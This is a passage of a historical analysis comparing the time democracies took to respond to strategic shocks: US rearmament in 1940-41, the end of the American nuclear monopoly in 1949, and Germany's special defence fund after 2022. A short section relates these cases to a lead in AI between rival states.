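| Lend-Lease Act | Bill introduced 10 January 1941 | Signed 11 March 1941 | 60 |
| Naval Act of 1938 | Bill introduced 4 March 1938 | Signed 17 May 1938 | 74 |
| Conscription | Bill introduced 20 June 1940 | Signed 16 September 1940 | 88 |
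| Naval Act of 1916 | Bill introduced 29 May 1916 | Signed 29 August 1916 | 92 |
| Destroyers for bases (no vote in Congress) | British request 15 May 1940 | Agreement 2 September 1940 | 110 |

The United States had never conscripted men in peacetime. A Democratic senator, Edward Burke, and a Republican congressman, James Wadsworth, introduced a bill to do so, which Roosevelt did not endorse publicly until August. Henry Stimson, the new secretary of war, told a House committee that Germany might conquer Britain within 30 days and take control of its fleet. According to a report in Papers Past, he thought the danger far greater than in June 1917, because an unbroken Allied line had given the United States time to prepare then. The bill passed the Senate 58 to 31 and the House 263 to 149. It limited service to a year and forbade sending conscripts outside the Western Hemisphere, except to American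 possessions.

The destroyer deal avoided a vote, but it still took longer than any of the acts. On 15 May Churchill asked for 40 or 50 old American destroyers. Roosevelt at first thought he would need the consent of Congress, which in June forbade him to hand over any ship unless the head of the navy certified that it was not essential to American defence. In late August the attorney general, Robert Jackson, advised that Roosevelt could make the exchange on his own authority. On 2 September the United States agreed to give Britain 50 destroyers in exchange for 99-year leases on eight bases, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force notes in *Air Corps Expands*. The comparison is a little unfair, because the time for the deal is counted from a private request instead of the introduction of a bill. A bill introduced in May might have taken longer, or failed. But Roosevelt still worried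 about Congress and the voters, even though he acted without a vote.

By the end of 1940 Britain was running out of gold and dollars to pay for American weapons. Churchill explained this to Roosevelt in a letter in early December, about a month after the presidential election. Roosevelt responded by proposing Lend-Lease, a law that would let him lend or give military supplies to any country whose defence he considered vital to the United States. It passed the House by 260 to 165 and the Senate by 60 to 31. In the House, 135 of the 159 Republicans who voted were against it. The bill took 60 days to become law, and Roosevelt signed it about three months after Churchill's letter.

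### Voters and the 1940 election

Most Americans wanted stronger defenses and wanted to stay out of the war. Senators received petitions on both points on 21 June, the day before France signed the armistice. According to the Congressional Record, people at a mass meeting in Fannin County, Texas, wanted aid for the Allies and compulsory military training, while groups in Michigan and Massachusetts wanted the country to keep out of the war. Some citizens of Salisbury, Maryland, asked Congress to stay in session and keep American boys out of war.

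Roosevelt worked within these limits. In his message of 10 July, he asked for the largest sum of the three and promised that the United States would not send men to fight in European wars. He was running for a third term, which no president had won, and the vote was on 5 November. In June he had brought two leading Republicans, including Stimson, into his cabinet. Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate, helped by supporting conscription in August. He criticized Roosevelt for completing the destroyer deal without Congress but didn't oppose sending the ships. If the Republicans had nominated someone who opposed both, conscription might not have passed until after the election, and Britain might have waited even longer for the destroyers.

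American support for military measures grew as France fell, but many people remained opposed. In Gallup polls, support for conscription rose from about half of Americans at the start of June 1940 to about two-thirds within weeks. In February 1941, 54 percent supported Lend-Lease without conditions, another 15 percent supported it with conditions such as staying out of the war, and 22 percent opposed it. In August 1941, more than a year after the fall of France, the House voted only 203 to 202 to keep the conscripts in service beyond their first year.

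The speed of the response therefore depended more on agreement than on urgency. Congress approved money for American defence almost unanimously. Aid to Britain was at least as urgent, since Britain was under attack, but it took longer because many voters thought it might lead to war.

### From laws to ships and aircraft

American factories built 1,800 military planes in 1938, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force. The *Air & Space Forces Magazine* introduction to *FDR's Fifty Thousand Airplanes* (2009) says that 50,000 a year was impossible when Roosevelt called for it and that he didn't mean the number literally. Monthly output reached that rate late in 1942, about two and a half years after he called for it.

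| Year | Military aircraft built in the United States (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,200 |
| 1940 | 6,000 |
| 1941 | 19,400 |
| 1942 | 47,800 |
| 1943 | 85,900 |
| 1944 | 96,300 |

Reporters had raised most of the obstacles at Roosevelt's press conference on 17 May, the day after the speech. They asked about shortages of skilled workers and aviation fuel, and whether industry could absorb so much money. Roosevelt expected machine tools to run short too. He also wanted new plants built between the Appalachians and the Rocky Mountains, out of reach of attack from the sea, although manufacturers preferred to extend the factories they had. Ford's huge new bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was in that region. Construction began in April 1941, the plant delivered its first complete bombers in the autumn of 1942, and it came close to its target of one an hour only in 1944.

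American industry had a head start because Britain and France had been ordering planes there since 1938. In 1939, French money paid for an extension to the Pratt & Whitney engine works in Connecticut. Roosevelt told Congress on 16 May 1940 that annual capacity for warplanes had more than doubled in a year, from about 6,000, mainly because of foreign orders. Actual output in 1940 was only about 6,000, so his figure probably described what the plants could make, not what they were making. He asked Congress not to hinder deliveries abroad, since foreign customers were paying for factories the United States would need. On the night of 16 June, as France prepared to ask for terms, British officials took over the French contracts in America so that the work could continue. The French decisions of 1938 and 1939 came too late to help France, but they shortened the implementation lag for its allies.

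Ships took longer. Admiral Stark's program was supposed to take five to seven years, but the shipyards built many types faster than that. The first destroyers of the Fletcher class, which made up most of the destroyers in the Two-Ocean Navy Act, entered service in June 1942. The first of the act's eight aircraft carriers, the *Lexington*, followed in February 1943 and the last in October 1944. None of the act's seven battleships entered service, because the navy found that it needed carriers and smaller ships more. The *Lexington* was commissioned 973 days after the bill was introduced. Congress took 30 of those days, or about 3 percent. At its 1938 pace, Congress would have taken about 7 percent of the total.

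Old American stock reached Britain much sooner than new production. In June 1940 the American army released about half a million rifles and 900 field guns left over from the First World War, and Britain had many of them by July, in time to rearm troops who had left their weapons in France. But many of the 50 old destroyers needed extensive repairs, and only about 30 were in British service by May 1941. New production under Lend-Lease supplied only about 2 percent of the British Empire's munitions in 1941, rising to about a quarter in 1943.

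### Speed or distance

Much of the record supports one reading of 1940, that democracies can act within weeks once they are frightened. Britain gave its government nearly unlimited power in a day and took three days to decide whether to seek peace terms. Congress took a month to authorize the largest naval program in its history, and it raised military spending steeply again after the Korean War began in 1950. Roosevelt was right to reject the claim, common at the time, that democracy could not cope with the methods of the dictatorships.

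The other reading is that geography saved both countries. Germany had neither the ships nor the control of the air to carry an army across the Channel. As long as Britain held out, Germany could not seriously threaten the United States, and from June 1941 most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union. The United States therefore had more than three years after the attack on France to get its new fleet and air force ready in strength. France had also voted money and mobilized before the attack, but the German army could reach it by land.

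The second reading explains more of the outcome. If Congress had taken three months over the navy act instead of one, the carriers would have arrived about two months later, and the war would probably have ended the same way. If the United States had had only six months to respond, even a vote on the first day would have produced hardly any new ships and few extra planes. Britain had only a few months in the summer of 1940, and it survived with fighters, radar and factories that it had begun years before, and with some help from old American stock.

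Quick decisions still mattered. The War Cabinet's choice in late May kept the war going, and without it the United States would have lost much of the time it later used. Emergency laws mattered most where a government already had something to direct, such as workers, existing factories or old rifles, and the date of the vote made little difference where it had to build from nothing.

The American program also shows a danger in deciding quickly and building slowly. The Two-Ocean Navy Act was public in July 1940, years before its ships would be ready. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength at the end of 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. The American oil embargo of 1941 was a more immediate reason for Japan to go to war, but the planned American fleet gave Japan a growing reason not to wait. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941,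 before any of the new carriers were ready, and captured Guam three days later.

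## The American nuclear monopoly and its end, 1945 to 1951

The United States ended the war with Japan as the only country with atomic bombs, having dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The lead came suddenly to almost everyone outside the secret Manhattan Project, which had built the bombs, and many people expected the new weapon to decide all future wars. The United States did not come to dominate the Soviet Union through its monopoly, which ended after four years when the Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

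Unlike in 1940, when the democracies were responding to someone else's advantage, the United States held the advantage in 1945, and the Soviet Union and Britain responded to it. After September 1949 the United States had to respond in turn, and its records show in detail how it spent the time.

### The Soviet bomb

Stalin started a crash program to build an atomic bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 the State Defense Committee (1945), the small body through which he had run the war, created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The decree put the new committee in charge of everything from prospecting for uranium to producing a bomb, and gave it its own account at the state bank. No other organization could interfere with the work or ask about it without special permission. The decree also put Beria in charge of gathering foreign intelligence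 on atomic bombs.

The two weeks make the Soviet government's response look slightly more impressive than it was, because the government did not start from nothing. The same body, the State Committee of Defence, had told the Academy of Sciences in *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) to resume research on nuclear fission and to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. Soviet spies were reporting on British and American work by then, but the program stayed small until Hiroshima.

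The test came four years and nine days after the decree of August 1945. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years after the American army took charge of it, so the Soviet program was slower even though it had help the Americans had lacked. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory as part of the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) directed the new Soviet design bureau to build an analogue of that bomb. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified American documents, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Soviet scientists also knew for certain that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known when they began.

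A shortage of uranium probably held the Soviet program back more than a shortage of knowledge did. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known rich ore, which contained 50 percent uranium or more, while Soviet mines often had only 1 or 2 percent ore. The Soviet Union seized uranium in Germany in 1945 and took over mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Its first small reactor ran in December 1946, and its first large one, which made the plutonium for the first Soviet test, started in June 1948. Stolen drawings could not replace the uranium or the reactors. Recognition and decision together took less than 1 percent of the time from Hiroshima to the test, and nearly all the rest went into mines, reactors and chemical plants.

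### What American analysts expected

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates. In October 1946 the analysts thought the Soviet Union could start producing a bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could do so before 1953. In July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable one, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr notes that they repeated it again on 20 September, after an American aircraft had collected debris from the explosion.

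The analysts expected a late Soviet bomb mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys had shown little usable ore there. The analysts also assumed, with little direct evidence, that their own governments' purchases of foreign ore and restrictions on equipment exports were working.

The analysts had evidence against it. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only known use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and according to Steury the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but they set this aside because it did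 not fit their figures for Soviet ore. Their report gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb in the worst case, only four months after the first Soviet test actually took place, but they did not adopt that date as their forecast.

Steury suggests several reasons for the mistake. The analysts were mostly scientists and may have trusted geological data more than reports from informants. They also paid the subject little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt mainly with the Soviet atomic program. Its staff were busy with Berlin, Italy and whether the Soviet Union wanted a war. They thought it did not, and later research has supported them. French intelligence had a similar problem in the spring of 1940, when a firm expectation made contrary reports easy to explain away.

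Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the agency's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb had been off by only "a few months". This was fair for the earliest date the CIA had considered possible. The committee's chairman then read out the date the CIA had considered most probable, which was nearly four years off.

### The British decision

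Britain had helped build the bomb, but the United States shut it out afterwards. Clement Attlee, prime minister since July 1945, saw the weapon's importance at once. In a memorandum of 28 August, which the essay *Wasn't Attlee wrong?* reproduces, he told his colleagues that time was short and that only a bold course, by which he meant international control, could save civilization. According to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), he pressed President Truman for cooperation and control but received little more than reassurance. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with close allies.

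British ministers decided in stages to build their own bomb. A British Academy chronology shows that on 18 December 1945 the cabinet's atomic committee authorized a reactor at Windscale to make plutonium. On 25 October 1946 it discussed a second plant, to enrich uranium, at a cost of £30 million to £40 million over five years. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the president of the Board of Trade, said the country could not afford it. Ernest Bevin, now foreign secretary, insisted that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and won the argument.

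On 8 January 1947, at its only meeting, a special committee called GEN 163 formally decided to build an atomic weapon. The spending ministers, Dalton and Cripps, did not attend, and the UK Government's historians write that their absence was no coincidence. Attlee had shortened the argument by leaving out the people most likely to object. Parliament heard nothing until May 1948, when a minister referred to atomic weapons in passing. Secrecy also slowed the start of the project. William Penney, the scientist who was to lead it, learned of the decision only in May 1947, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

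Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. The government had taken 17 months after Hiroshima to decide to build one, and building it took another five years and nine months. An earlier decision might not have saved all 17 months, because the bomb needed plutonium and work on the reactor was already under way. Britain was an ally of the United States, and several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb and remembered how it was made. It still finished three years after the Soviet Union, which had spent far more and put the bomb ahead of almost everything else.

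Britain's reasons for building its own bomb would also apply to a middle power today. The United States had not guaranteed Britain's defence, and the North Atlantic Treaty was still more than two years away. British ministers wanted a nuclear deterrent that did not depend on American goodwill, even though they knew the country was nearly out of money.

### Few bombs and fewer bombers

The Soviet Union had four years to build a bomb partly because the United States had very few to use against it. The American government released official stockpile figures for this period in 1993 (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). The figures below come from the Department of Energy (1993), with a table from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* for comparison.

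| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 549 |

The two series differ by a factor of two or more in some of the early years, but in both, most of the growth came late. In the official series, the stockpile doubled about every nine and a half months between 1947 and 1951. But it started from almost nothing, and more than half of the bombs in the 1951 stockpile were built after the monopoly ended. The first bomb designed for mass production went into production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

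Even the official numbers make the early stockpile look readier than it was. In April 1947 it probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Each bomb weighed about five tons, so crews had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over the pit and hoist the bomb into the aircraft.

The United States also had limited means of delivering its atomic bombs. Through 1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29s modified to carry them, all in one unit in New Mexico. The planes could not reach Soviet targets and return without overseas bases, so American war plans assumed the use of bases in Britain, Egypt and India. After General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force, he ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949. By his account, no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

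American officers doubted that bombing would be enough to defeat the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked a committee to assess a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs. The United States did not have that many bombs until 1949. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), the committee found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might strengthen it. In Holloway's summary, the committee concluded in May 1949 that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

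Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have occupied much of Western Europe. American officials estimated that it had 175 divisions in 1950, when the American army had 10. Many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but Western Europe had few forces to stop them. American planners at first assumed that they would have to abandon the continent, but by 1948 they hoped to retreat only to the Rhine and hold there. In effect, each side held cities hostage, since the United States could destroy Soviet cities and the Soviet army could seize those of Western Europe.

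The monopoly therefore gave the United States less influence than one might expect. Truman's government hoped to use it as leverage, but Stalin blockaded West Berlin anyway in June 1948. The United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry atomic bombs. The bomb may well have discouraged Stalin from going further, but as far as historians can tell, he was not planning to invade Western Europe, so it is hard to say how much difference the bomb made.

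If the Soviet Union had first tested a bomb in mid-1953, as the CIA expected, the American lead might have been much larger. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs by the Department of Energy's count, as well as better aircraft, and it tested a hydrogen bomb that November. The year or two that spies saved the Soviet program may have mattered because the American stockpile was growing so quickly. A two-year delay would have moved the Soviet test from 1949 to 1951, when the United States had about two and a half times as many bombs.

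### Proposals for preventive war

A state with a temporary monopoly has an obvious reason to consider attacking before the monopoly ends, which is a simple case of the commitment problem. Several Americans made this argument. Gentile shows that preventive war never became official policy but had supporters in high positions throughout these years.

The most serious proposal came from the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. In its final report, in December 1947, the board argued that there was no good defence against a surprise atomic attack and that the United States should change its traditional definition of aggression so that it could strike first. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this, and marked the relevant paragraphs for him because the choice was political. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, explained that the proposal involved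 a law making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

Others argued publicly for war or the threat of it. General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's air power before it could strike counted as defence. After he recommended attacking the Soviet Union in a 1950 interview, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, removed him from his post. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in Boston that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", but the government disowned the speech. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons.

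The fullest official case against preventive war is in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy review from April 1950, which lists such a war as one of four possible courses. *NSC 68* argues that an atomic attack would be powerful but would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It predicts a long war that would destroy much of what the United States wanted to protect in Western Europe. It also predicts that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and doubt that the war was just, and that even more people abroad would feel the same. It makes an exception for striking when a Soviet attack is already on its way or about to begin.

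It is hard to tell how much of this restraint was moral, because the military and moral arguments supported the same conclusion. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But Gentile warns that Truman was reading the later idea of deterrence back into these years, when planners were thinking about how to win a war. The government's rejection of both Anderson and Matthews's speech is better evidence, because it came in the summer of 1950, when the Soviet Union had very few bombs and was backing an enemy that American troops were fighting in Korea.

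The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) makes the broader claim that no American president who faced the real prospect of nuclear war has believed dominance was achievable or safe. The record of these years fits that claim but is only a weak test of it, because Truman never had the option of a quick victory with few losses, and nobody knows what he would have done if he had.

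### Detection and the hydrogen bomb

The United States learned of the Soviet test quickly, despite the bad forecast. Burr writes that in September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting foreign atomic explosions. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, was among those who pressed for such a system, in case of an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim version was working routinely by the spring of 1949, only a few months before the Soviet test.

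On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. The detection system had produced 111 earlier alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. This time further flights, two laboratories and the British government confirmed that the particles came from a bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place. According to the History News Network, the White House wanted to forestall Soviet boasting. The announcement surprised Soviet leaders, who had hoped to keep the test secret so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own program.

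The recognition lag for the explosion itself was therefore less than a month, but American officials took longer to work out what it meant. They had relied on the monopoly to make up for a small army, and now had to ask whether that still made sense.

After the Soviet test, American officials first considered building a hydrogen bomb, which would get its energy from fusing light atoms and could be far more powerful than any atomic bomb. Nobody knew how to build one. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, advised against a crash program, partly on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs wanted research to begin at once. Truman asked Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to advise him. On 31 January 1950 they recommended that the commission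 find out whether such a weapon was feasible. Truman approved and announced this the same day, 130 days after announcing the Soviet test.

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The first Soviet thermonuclear weapon followed nine months later, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. It was less powerful and used a different design, and the Soviet Union did not test a full equivalent until November 1955. The American lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet weapon one counts, compared with four years for the atomic bomb.

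### NSC-68 and the budget calendar

On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb research, Truman ordered Acheson and Johnson to review all of American policy in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's planning staff, led the group that wrote the review, which became *NSC 68*. The official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff covers the review almost day by day.

The group finished its report in six weeks. The group warned that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to devastate Britain and to strike vital parts of North America. It recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. The report contained no cost estimates, but the group's members privately thought military spending should rise from $13 billion a year to $35 billion or even $50 billion. The Joint Chiefs, Acheson and Johnson all endorsed the report, and it reached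 Truman on 7 April 1950.

On 12 April Truman asked for an estimate of what *NSC 68* would cost instead of approving it, saying that he would not "buy a pig in a poke". A new committee set itself a deadline of 1 August for rough figures, and Johnson planned to judge in mid-November what was feasible. Most senior officials had already accepted the paper's assessment. The Bureau of the Budget, which had persuaded Truman to cap military spending at $13 billion, agreed that the military position was serious but thought that the paper neglected poverty and the need for land reform, which Communist movements exploited.

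The annual budget was a large part of the problem. The American fiscal year then began on 1 July.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1949 | The Pentagon begins work on the budget for fiscal year 1951 |
| 29 August 1949 | Soviet test |
| 9 January 1950 | Truman asks Congress for about $13 billion for fiscal year 1951 |
| 1 March 1950 | Johnson sets a ceiling of $12.2 billion for the services in fiscal year 1952 |
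| 7 April 1950 | *NSC 68* reaches Truman |
| 25 June 1950 | North Korea invades South Korea |
| September 1950 | Congress votes an extra $11.7 billion, and Truman approves *NSC 68* |

Officials had started on the 1951 budget six months before the Soviet test, and Truman sent it to Congress before he ordered the review. The ceiling for 1952, issued five weeks before the review was finished, was $169 million lower than the first request for 1951. Under the normal timetable, the services would send their 1952 budgets to the Bureau of the Budget in September 1950, Congress would see them in January 1951, and the money would become available that July. Most of Truman's advisers had accepted the threat in April 1950, but the first regular funding to meet it would thus have come almost 15 months later, 22 months after the Soviet test.

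The ceilings also affected what officers were willing to say. The Joint Chiefs thought the 1951 budget was too small but defended it before Congress out of loyalty. In March 1950 they agreed to take the Soviet bomb into account as far as seemed practicable within the 1952 spending limits. The military member of Nitze's group at first used optimistic assumptions about Soviet strength that fitted the budget, and dropped them only when the State Department's members objected. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later thought he had been wrong to let economic limits shape his military advice. A budget cap can therefore lengthen the recognition lag as well as the decision lag.

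The administration and Congress took small steps to raise defence spending before the Korean War. Eisenhower, by then a university president, told the Senate in March that the budget needed perhaps $500 million more. In April Johnson asked for an extra $350 million, mostly for aircraft, and reportedly told associates that his economy program was dead. The House added $383 million in May. These sums came to about 3 percent of the budget. But Truman told reporters on 4 May that the next defence budget would be smaller.

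The law did not require Truman to wait. Congress could vote extra money at any time, as it had in May 1940, but somebody had to ask for it and give a reason in public. According to Nitze's biography, *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze hoped that Truman would declassify *NSC 68* to win support for higher spending, but Truman kept it secret. The invasion of South Korea provided a public reason, and Congress voted the extra $11.7 billion about three months later. Time's *Background For War* reported that price rises during those months had already reduced the number of aircraft the money would buy by 750, from a planned 5,300.

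The defence budget rose from $13 billion for 1950 to $48 billion for 1951 and $60 billion for 1952, according to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*. Spending rose more slowly than the budget. In a budget letter of 30 April 1951, Truman expected to spend $19.4 billion of the $47.6 billion enacted or recommended for fiscal year 1951, and $39.5 billion in 1952. Actual spending therefore took about two years to triple.

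Despite the delay, the United States had several years to respond, which was enough for even a slow build-up. Burr writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable atomic weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The Soviet bomb may have had an earlier effect by making Stalin more confident when he approved North Korea's plan to invade. If so, he helped bring about the American rearmament that he had hoped to avoid by keeping his test secret.

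### How far the comparison with AI holds

The shortage of bombs is the feature of the American monopoly least likely to recur with AI. Each bomb needed plutonium or enriched uranium from plants that took years to build, so the United States held its monopoly for two years before it had 20 bombs. A company can copy a finished AI model almost for free, and the number of copies it can run depends on how many chips it has. The leader might therefore have its full advantage soon after training ended. It would still need weapons, networks and trained people to turn a capable model into power over another state, much as the United States needed bombers in the 1940s. Putting these in place might take days for an attack on computer networks, but would probably take years for an army.

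Theft could help followers more than it did in the 1940s. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but it still needed four years to build the factories. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the working product and could run it as soon as enough chips were available. The supply of chips would then limit the thief as the supply of uranium limited Beria's bomb project. But a stolen model would quickly become outdated if the leader kept improving, and the thief would not learn from it how to train the next one. The leader might also guard its models better than Los Alamos guarded its drawings, because it would know how much it had to lose.

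The example of American restraint is harder to apply to AI. Truman had moral objections to a preventive war, but he also had few bombs and no way to protect Western Europe. A leader in AI who could disable a rival's defences without killing many people would face weaker moral and practical objections. On the other hand, no rival could answer an American attack with nuclear weapons before 1949, whereas China, Russia and the United States can all respond to an attack that way today. If Fearon is right that AI would not make a disarming strike reliable, the main rivals are safer in this respect than the Soviet Union was in 1946, but countries without nuclear weapons are not.

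A lead in AI might also be harder to recognize. Laboratories could analyze debris from the Soviet test, and within a month the argument about whether the Soviet Union had a bomb was over. AI may have no equivalent moment, since a company can train a model and use it internally without announcing it. Analysts could count large data centres, which are visible and use a lot of electricity. But in 1947, analysts trusted their estimate of Soviet uranium over the railway cars of calcium that contradicted it. An estimate of a rival's AI based mainly on how many chips the rival was supposed to have could be wrong in the same way.

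## Germany's rearmament after February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, an extra €100 billion. The governing parties and the main opposition agreed that the danger was real, and the invasion gave them a public reason to spend more. Truman had no such reason in the spring of 1950, when most of his advisers accepted the Soviet threat but North Korea had not yet invaded the South. Despite these advantages, Germany needed more than three years to settle how to pay for a lasting build-up, and it will need many more to finish one.

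### The speech and the special fund

Scholz spoke on a Sunday to a special session of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. In *Regierungserklärung von Bundeskanzler Olaf Scholz* (2022), he called the day of the invasion a *Zeitenwende*, a turning point in the continent's history. Besides the €100 billion, he promised to spend more than 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence every year. Germany had spent about 1.5 percent, or €47 billion, in 2021, according to Eurasia Review's *Germany Boosts Defense Spending In Response To Russia's War On Ukraine* (2022).

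The government could not simply borrow the money, because the German constitution, the Basic Law, has contained a *debt brake* since 2009. This limits the federal government's new borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP in a normal year, with some allowance for recessions. In 2022 that was about €13 billion. In an emergency, a majority of the Bundestag's members can suspend the limit for one year at a time.

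In the same session, Finance Minister Christian Lindner said that the Bundeswehr's running costs would stay in the normal budget, under the debt brake, but that this budget could not make up for at least 15 years of neglect (Bundesregierung, 2022). The government therefore wanted to create a *special fund* with its own right to borrow and to write this exception to the debt brake into the Basic Law.

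This roundabout method suited a three-party coalition. Scholz's Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and Lindner's Free Democrats (FDP) together had 416 of the 736 seats, but no two had a majority, so each party could veto any budget. More money for defence had to come from higher taxes, cuts elsewhere or debt. The FDP had ruled out higher taxes and wanted to keep the debt brake, while the SPD wanted to protect social spending and the Greens climate spending. A single large loan outside the normal budget let all three avoid this argument for at least a few years.

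Amending the Basic Law also gave the opposition a veto, because an amendment needs two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the 16 states sit. The coalition was 75 seats short in the Bundestag and needed votes from the conservative Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party (CDU/CSU). At the first reading on 27 April, the coalition asked for those votes, and the CDU/CSU demanded changes (Bundestag, *Grundgesetzänderung für ein „Sondervermögen Bundeswehr“*, 2022).

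The parties disagreed about what counted as defence. The Greens had wanted the fund to cover cyber security and civil protection too, according to two of their members in *Persönliche Erklärung zum Sondervermögen für die Bundeswehr* (Müller-Gemmeke and Aeffner, 2022). The conservatives wanted all of it for the armed forces, and they got their way on 29 May. The FDP announced in *Einigung zu Bundeswehr-Sondervermögen steht* (2022) that the fund was solely for equipping the Bundeswehr. The Greens' projects had to compete for money in the normal budget (Duitsland Instituut, 2022). The Bundestag passed the amendment on 3 June by 567 votes to 96. A week later the Bundesrat approved it with 55 of 69 votes, nine more than it needed (Hessische Staatskanzlei, 2022).

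The decision took 103 days from the speech. The government spent the first 45 on its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 87a)* (Bundesregierung 2022). The conservatives agreed to it 46 days later, and the two votes took another 12 days. Measured from the bill, as the American acts of 1940 and 1941 were, the constitutional change took 58 days, about as long as Lend-Lease took in Congress.

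### Contracts and payments

Germany spent none of the fund in 2022, and Eva Högl, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, wrote in her *Annual Report 2022 (64th Report)* (2023) that "not a single cent" had reached the soldiers. She also said that they had even less equipment than before the invasion, according to the BBC's *German military boost fails to spend single euro* (2023). Germany had sent weapons and ammunition to Ukraine and could not replace them quickly.

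Payments understate progress in the first year, because governments pay for much equipment only on delivery. But contracts were also slow. The Bundestag's budget committee has to approve every purchase above €25 million. In 2022 it approved 24 purchases worth about €22 billion, including the American F-35 fighter, but Högl found at the end of the year that most decisions and nearly all of the work were still to come.

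Her report traces much of the delay to procedures that predated the war. The Bundeswehr had been trying since 2013 to buy a flight helmet that American forces had worn since the 1990s, but the army, air force and navy first had to agree on what it should do. In 2009 the Bundeswehr helped develop a kit for detecting nerve agents. Its own institute recommended buying the kit in 2011, but the request was not submitted until 2016, and officials did not choose a product until 2022. A shortage of money hardly explains either delay.

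Within a month of seeing the draft, parliament passed a law to speed up military procurement, which took effect on 19 July 2022. It also approved €2.4 billion for helmets, packs and combat clothing, which brought forward expected delivery to all soldiers from 2031 to 2025. Högl estimated that ammunition would require €20 billion or more, but the special fund did not cover it, and the 2023 budget provided only €1.1 billion. Manufacturers wanted multi-year commitments before they expanded their factories. Ministers and the companies met to discuss this on 28 November 2022, nine months after the invasion.

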